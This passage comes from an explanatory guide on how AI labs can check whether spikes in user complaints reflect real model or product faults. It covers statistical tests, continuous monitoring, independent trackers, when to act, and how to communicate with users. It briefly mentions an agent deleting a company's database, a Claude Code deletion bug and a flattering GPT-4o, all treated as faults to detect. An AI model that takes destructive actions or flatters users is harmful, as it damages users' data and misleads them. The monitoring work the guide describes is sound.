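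The answer depends on what the lab assumes about attention. The rate among web users rose by a quarter. If the story raised every group's rate by the same proportion, the desktop rate would have risen from 8% to 10% without any fault, and the update would explain only 1 percentage point of the increase. Both assumptions suggest a fault here, but they could lead to different conclusions in a closer case, so the lab should choose one before it sees the results.

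The method also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The lab can check whether they did in earlier weeks, but it can't easily check whether a story that named the desktop app made desktop users more suspicious than web users. And if both groups share a faulty server, both will get worse responses, and the subtraction will hide the fault.

A lab can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who receives an update first. After its 2026 Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the rollout continues. If the first 5% of users are a random sample, any difference between them and everyone else comes from the update or from chance, unless people know which group they are in.

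### Why standing evaluations miss faults

Labs already run large sets of test questions, and these tests still missed most of the confirmed faults. One reason is sample size. Suppose a model normally passes 60% of its tests and a fault lowers this to 57%, a decline about as large as the one that Anthropic eventually measured for its word limits. The number of runs needed on each version is approximately:

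**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For pass rates of 60% and 57%, n is about 4,200.

| Fall in the pass rate | Independent runs needed on each version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | About 380 |
| 60% to 55% | About 1,500 |
| 60% to 57% | About 4,200 |
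| 60% to 59% | About 38,000 |
| 60% to 59.5% | About 150,000 |

Samples this large are affordable for short questions but not always for agents. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, gives a price of 1 cent to $1 per trial, so two sets of 4,200 would cost between $84 and $8,400. Running 42 questions 100 times each is not a substitute for running 4,200 different questions, because the fault might affect none of the 42.

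The last row roughly matches a fault that ruins the answers to 0.8% of requests, the share that Claude's routing bug affected at first. The average falls by only about half a point because it includes all the requests that the fault didn't touch. But if the service handles a million conversations a day and the fault stays with a conversation once it starts, 8,000 people a day get nothing useful.

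Testing each group of servers separately makes the same fault obvious. A healthy group that passes 60% of tests would fail ten in a row only about once in 10,000 tries, while the broken group would do so every time. But the lab has to know which ways of dividing the servers matter, and it usually learns that only after a fault.

#### Comparing answers one by one

A lab needs far fewer runs if it asks both versions the same questions and compares them question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test for this that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test uses only the "flips", the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the model hasn't got worse, flips should go in each direction equally often.

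Suppose a lab runs the same 1,000 questions twice and 100 results flip, 65 from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. The pass rate has fallen by 3 points. If flips in either direction were equally likely, 65 or more would go from right to wrong less than once in 500 times, so this is strong evidence of a decline. Treating the two pass rates as unrelated samples would show nothing unusual. When 10% of questions flip, a lab needs about 870 questions to detect a 3-point fall with 80% power, compared with 4,200 for separate samples.

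Flips alone are not a sign of damage. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its scores flipped because of small rounding differences. Changing the hardware or the serving software, which in theory should not affect the answers, flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of scores. A user who repeats an old prompt and gets a worse answer may be seeing only this kind of variation.

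In its most sensitive result, the study detected a fall of 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions after the researchers stored part of a model's working memory less precisely. But with the same number of questions and flips, the main test would miss a true fall of that size about a third of the time. The researchers also counted a decline if any of three tests reached the 5% level, so the overall false alarm rate can exceed 5%.

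They suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results never flip. In ten deliberately noisy runs of one large test, the results for 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed, and the remaining questions still captured between 86% and 89% of the flips that real modifications caused. This works well for detecting small losses of precision, but it is riskier for an unknown fault, which could cause errors on questions the model had always answered correctly.

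#### Testing the wrong thing

More runs don't help if the test leaves out the conditions that trigger the fault. Claude Code's deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so an ordinary test, which starts a new session and finishes it without a long break, would miss it.

Code that passes an automated test may also not be good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code that had passed SWE-bench, a popular, automatically marked programming test. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. An update could therefore make a model's code clumsier without changing its score, and users who complained would be right.

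### Checks that run all the time

A lab can send the same test prompts to the live service at regular intervals, so that when reports spike, it can compare new results with recent ones from before the trouble started. If it begins testing only after the spike, it will have no recent results to compare with.

A lab can check for real changes cheaply by sending a model the same short prompt at regular intervals. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten companies, for more than four months in total. They asked for one token in reply and the probabilities the model had given to the leading candidates for that token. These probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside a service's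 usual range. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes and asked four companies about some of them. Two companies didn't reply. The other two wouldn't share details, though one said it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 therefore has a confirmed cause.

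Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text. It uses prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied. An unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that it gives the same answer every time. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One company's public changelog confirmed one of these, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one. *You've Changed*, a 2025 paper, proposes comparing the statistics of longer texts instead, and suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories.

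These methods can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it did any harm. For example, a switch to equally good hardware could set off an alarm. They can also miss faults outside the model. All three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in the product around the model, so sending "x" to the API would not have revealed them.

Tests can also miss faults that affect few requests. When the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a prompt sent once an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. A lab can detect such faults more easily than outsiders because it can send prompts directly to every group of servers. It can also write test sessions that resemble real use, including one that resumes after an hour's break. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, but the next faults were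 in Claude Code, so what the tests cover matters as much as how often they run.

#### Reading a sample of real conversations

A random sample of real conversations can give a direct estimate of how common a fault is, because it includes situations that nobody thought to write test prompts for and users who never complain. A lab needs to sample about 370 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects 0.8% of conversations. It needs more if reviewers sometimes miss the fault.

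Privacy limits a lab's ability to check reports against users' conversations. A lab could ask users for permission, but those who agree may use the model differently from those who refuse. It could also use software to search conversations for a known symptom and report only totals, so that nobody reads the text. This works for faults such as the stray Thai characters of 2025, after which Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Complaints that answers have become shallow take judgement to assess, so this method doesn't suit them.

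#### Blind comparison with an earlier version

For complaints of that kind, reviewers can compare answers from the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Reviewers who knew might confirm what they had read online. Suppose the reviewers prefer the old version in 120 of 200 pairs. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

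The old version has to include the old system prompt, settings and serving software, and labs may not keep all of these working. Reviewers can also prefer worse responses, as users of the flattering GPT-4o did, so it helps to ask about specific failures as well as overall preference.

### How to look every day without constant false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. A lab that runs a separate test every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing changes. Raising the threshold lowers that chance, but small declines then take longer to detect.

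The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, deals with this by adding up small deviations over time:

**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)**

Here xₜ is today's number of failed tests, m is the usual number and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total Sₜ can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't delay the alarm when a fault occurs. The lab raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h.

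Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests a day, and failures average 400 with a standard deviation of 15. Each day, the lab subtracts 407.5 from the number of failures and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. An alarm goes off when the total reaches 75. On ordinary days the total tends to fall back to zero. If a fault adds 15 failures a day, the total rises by an average of 7.5 a day and reaches 75 after about ten days. If the fault adds 45, the alarm goes off within two or three days. False alarms occur about once in two and a half years, provided that the counts are roughly normal and independent from day to day. An alarm that responds only to a single day with more than 445 failures would produce false alarms about as often, but would take about 44 days on average to detect the smaller fault.

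CUSUM requires the lab to decide in advance what to count. Newer methods relax this requirement by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose 40% of test answers normally fail. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on a higher failure rate, so each failure multiplies the money by 1.25 and each success multiplies it by 0.83. These odds are fair, so the gambler can't expect to gain if nothing has changed. The chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%, no matter how often the lab checks the total. If the failure rate rises to 50%, the money grows by about 2% per answer and typically reaches $100 after about 225 answers.

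The gambler may also change the bet as evidence comes in, but must place each bet before seeing the next result. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let software learn what kind of change to look for. In one version, a language model proposes possible changes in plain words and bets on them. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes doctors' notes, the learning methods detected changes sooner than fixed methods with the same false alarm rate.

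The method starts a new bet at every step because the date of a change is unknown. A limit of 100 guarantees at least 100 observations on average before a false alarm, which is weaker than capping the chance of ever having one at 1%. The guarantee is also only approximate, because the method estimates what is normal from a sample of earlier data. Samples as small as 30 still worked well in the experiments.

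With enough data, a test can detect a decline too small for anyone to notice, so *AgentAssay* requires a change to be large enough to matter as well as statistically significant. The failure rate can also rise without any fault in the model because users behave differently, for example when students return in September and ask harder questions.

### What independent trackers can add

Several outsiders now test models continuously and publish the results. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* page, the site gives each of 25 models seven programming tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each. It tests reasoning and tool use daily and applies a method related to CUSUM to the daily results. It also runs two short prompts every hour to catch sudden collapses.

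On 8 November 2026, none of its detectors showed an alarm for any model, including three Gemini models. This is some evidence against a large, recent decline in the Gemini models that users complained about that autumn. The tests don't cover the Gemini app, images or the limits on cheaper plans, so they don't rule out a problem there. A detector that compares a model with its recent past could also miss a decline that began months earlier.

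The site tested how quickly it detects declines by adding artificial faults to old data. Using hourly prompts, it detected all 22 drops from 100 points to 50, typically within four hours. This is reassuring for large drops, but a 3-point drop is much harder to detect. The site sells a service that routes requests away from declining models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Cost limits how much testing most trackers can do. Chauvin and colleagues mention one that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A tracker that can afford 50 programming tasks a day has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on each daily score, so one bad day on its chart is usually chance variation. Pooling a week's results reduces the margin to about 5 points, which is still too wide to detect the 3-point fall in the earlier example.

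A tracker's data are valuable during a spike because they include results from before the complaints and the lab did not choose them. The lab can check whether scores changed on the date that users name. Unchanged scores are useful evidence only if the tracker tests the same product that the complaining users use and runs enough tasks to detect the decline they describe.

### When to act before the cause is known

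These checks can take weeks, and a real fault does harm in the meantime. Suppose an action costs C whether or not there is a fault, and would avert a loss of L if there is one. If the probability of a fault is p, acting averts p × L on average. That is more than the cost when:

**p > C / L**

This rule is the same as the earlier threshold for investigating, C / (C + M), if M is the net benefit of acting, L − C.

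L includes only the harm that the action would prevent. Suppose a fault would cost users $50,000 a day, and restoring the old version would cost $60,000. If engineers need four more days to find the cause, restoring the old version now would prevent $200,000 in harm, so the lab should act if the probability of a fault is above 30%. If they will find the cause by tomorrow, restoring it now would prevent only $50,000 in harm, so waiting is better even if a fault is certain.

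A lab needs less evidence to take a less disruptive action, and it rarely has to choose between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several possible responses to an alarm, including a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending one feature. Pausing a rollout is often less disruptive still. In 2025 Anthropic reversed a change for Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the compiler error there. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, after finding that this no longer slowed the model much. It didn't need strong evidence for either step because it had little to lose.

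#### One severe report against a thousand mild ones

The rule also explains why the number of complaints is a poor guide to urgency. The following cases are invented.

| | One severe report | 1,000 mild complaints |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent deleted a company's database, and the logs show the command | Users find answers long-winded |
| Probability of a new fault | 40% | 30% |
| Possible action | Require confirmation before any deletion | Restore the previous version |
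| Cost of acting | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss averted if there is a fault | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Act if the probability exceeds | 2% | 60% |

The lab should act on the single report and keep investigating the thousand complaints. The complaints are weaker evidence than they look, because users may have copied one another. The logs, however, show what the agent did. The only doubt is whether this is a new fault that will happen again. Even if the probability of that were as low as 3%, requiring confirmation would still be worthwhile.

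Mild faults can also justify action if they affect enough people. If the long-winded answers affected ten times as many people, acting would avert a loss of $2.5 million and the threshold would fall to 6%. The lab should estimate how many people have the problem from its logs, because the number who complain depends heavily on publicity.

Some harms can't be measured in dollars, and people will disagree about how to value a dangerous medical answer. A lab can partly avoid these problems by agreeing in advance which kinds of report always trigger a particular action. Staff then don't have to make that decision during a crisis, when they may be tempted to defend a recent launch.

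The lab can also test a spike by restoring an old version for a random half of users first. A real fault should then disappear in that half only. If complaints fall equally in both halves, the drop is probably due to the news fading. This test isn't acceptable for a severe fault, because it leaves half of the users exposed.

The lab should confirm that any repair has reached users. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found Claude Code's word limits in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. That user may have been running an old copy of the software, but the limits would still have affected them.

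### What to tell users during a spike

A public statement can prompt more reports, so the lab should save a copy of its data before making one and analyse later reports separately. It can also ask open questions, because "Tell us the version, the time and what happened" will produce better evidence than "Have you noticed Claude forgetting things?"

A lab can help identify informed reports by temporarily withholding one detail from the public. Suppose engineers suspect that a fault affects only sessions resumed after an hour. If they don't mention this publicly at first and most new reports still come from resumed sessions, people are probably describing what they saw. If resumed sessions are no more common among the reports than among all sessions, copying or ordinary errors are more likely. A lab should never withhold information that users need to protect themselves.

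Saying nothing is also risky, because users tend to supply their own explanation. In these episodes, they often blamed deliberate throttling. A denial can be worse if it covers more than the lab has checked, and Anthropic's first response angered some Claude Code users in spring 2026. "Our API tests are normal, and we are still checking Claude Code" would have been accurate. The evidence about trust is anecdotal, since it comes from people angry enough to post, and it doesn't show how many customers a better statement would have kept.

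Anthropic's updates in September 2025 are a better example. Its first notice listed the affected models and dates for the two bugs it had found so far and promised another update by the end of the week. That update and the later postmortem both came on time. The notice's one weakness was that it described the routing bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, although the share had peaked at 16%. A lab that doesn't yet know how many people a fault has affected should say that it doesn't know.

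Announcing changes before anyone complains would prevent some suspicion. InfoQ quotes a commenter who felt deceived because Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling users. A public changelog would also let users compare the dates of their bad sessions with the dates of changes, although people could blame any entry for their problems.

Compensation needs some care too, because offering it only to users who complain would reward them for filing reports in the middle of a spike. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers in April 2026, and OpenAI reset limits and refunded credits after finding a billing bug during its Codex inquiry, according to Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?* Neither company required customers to file a complaint to qualify for the reset.
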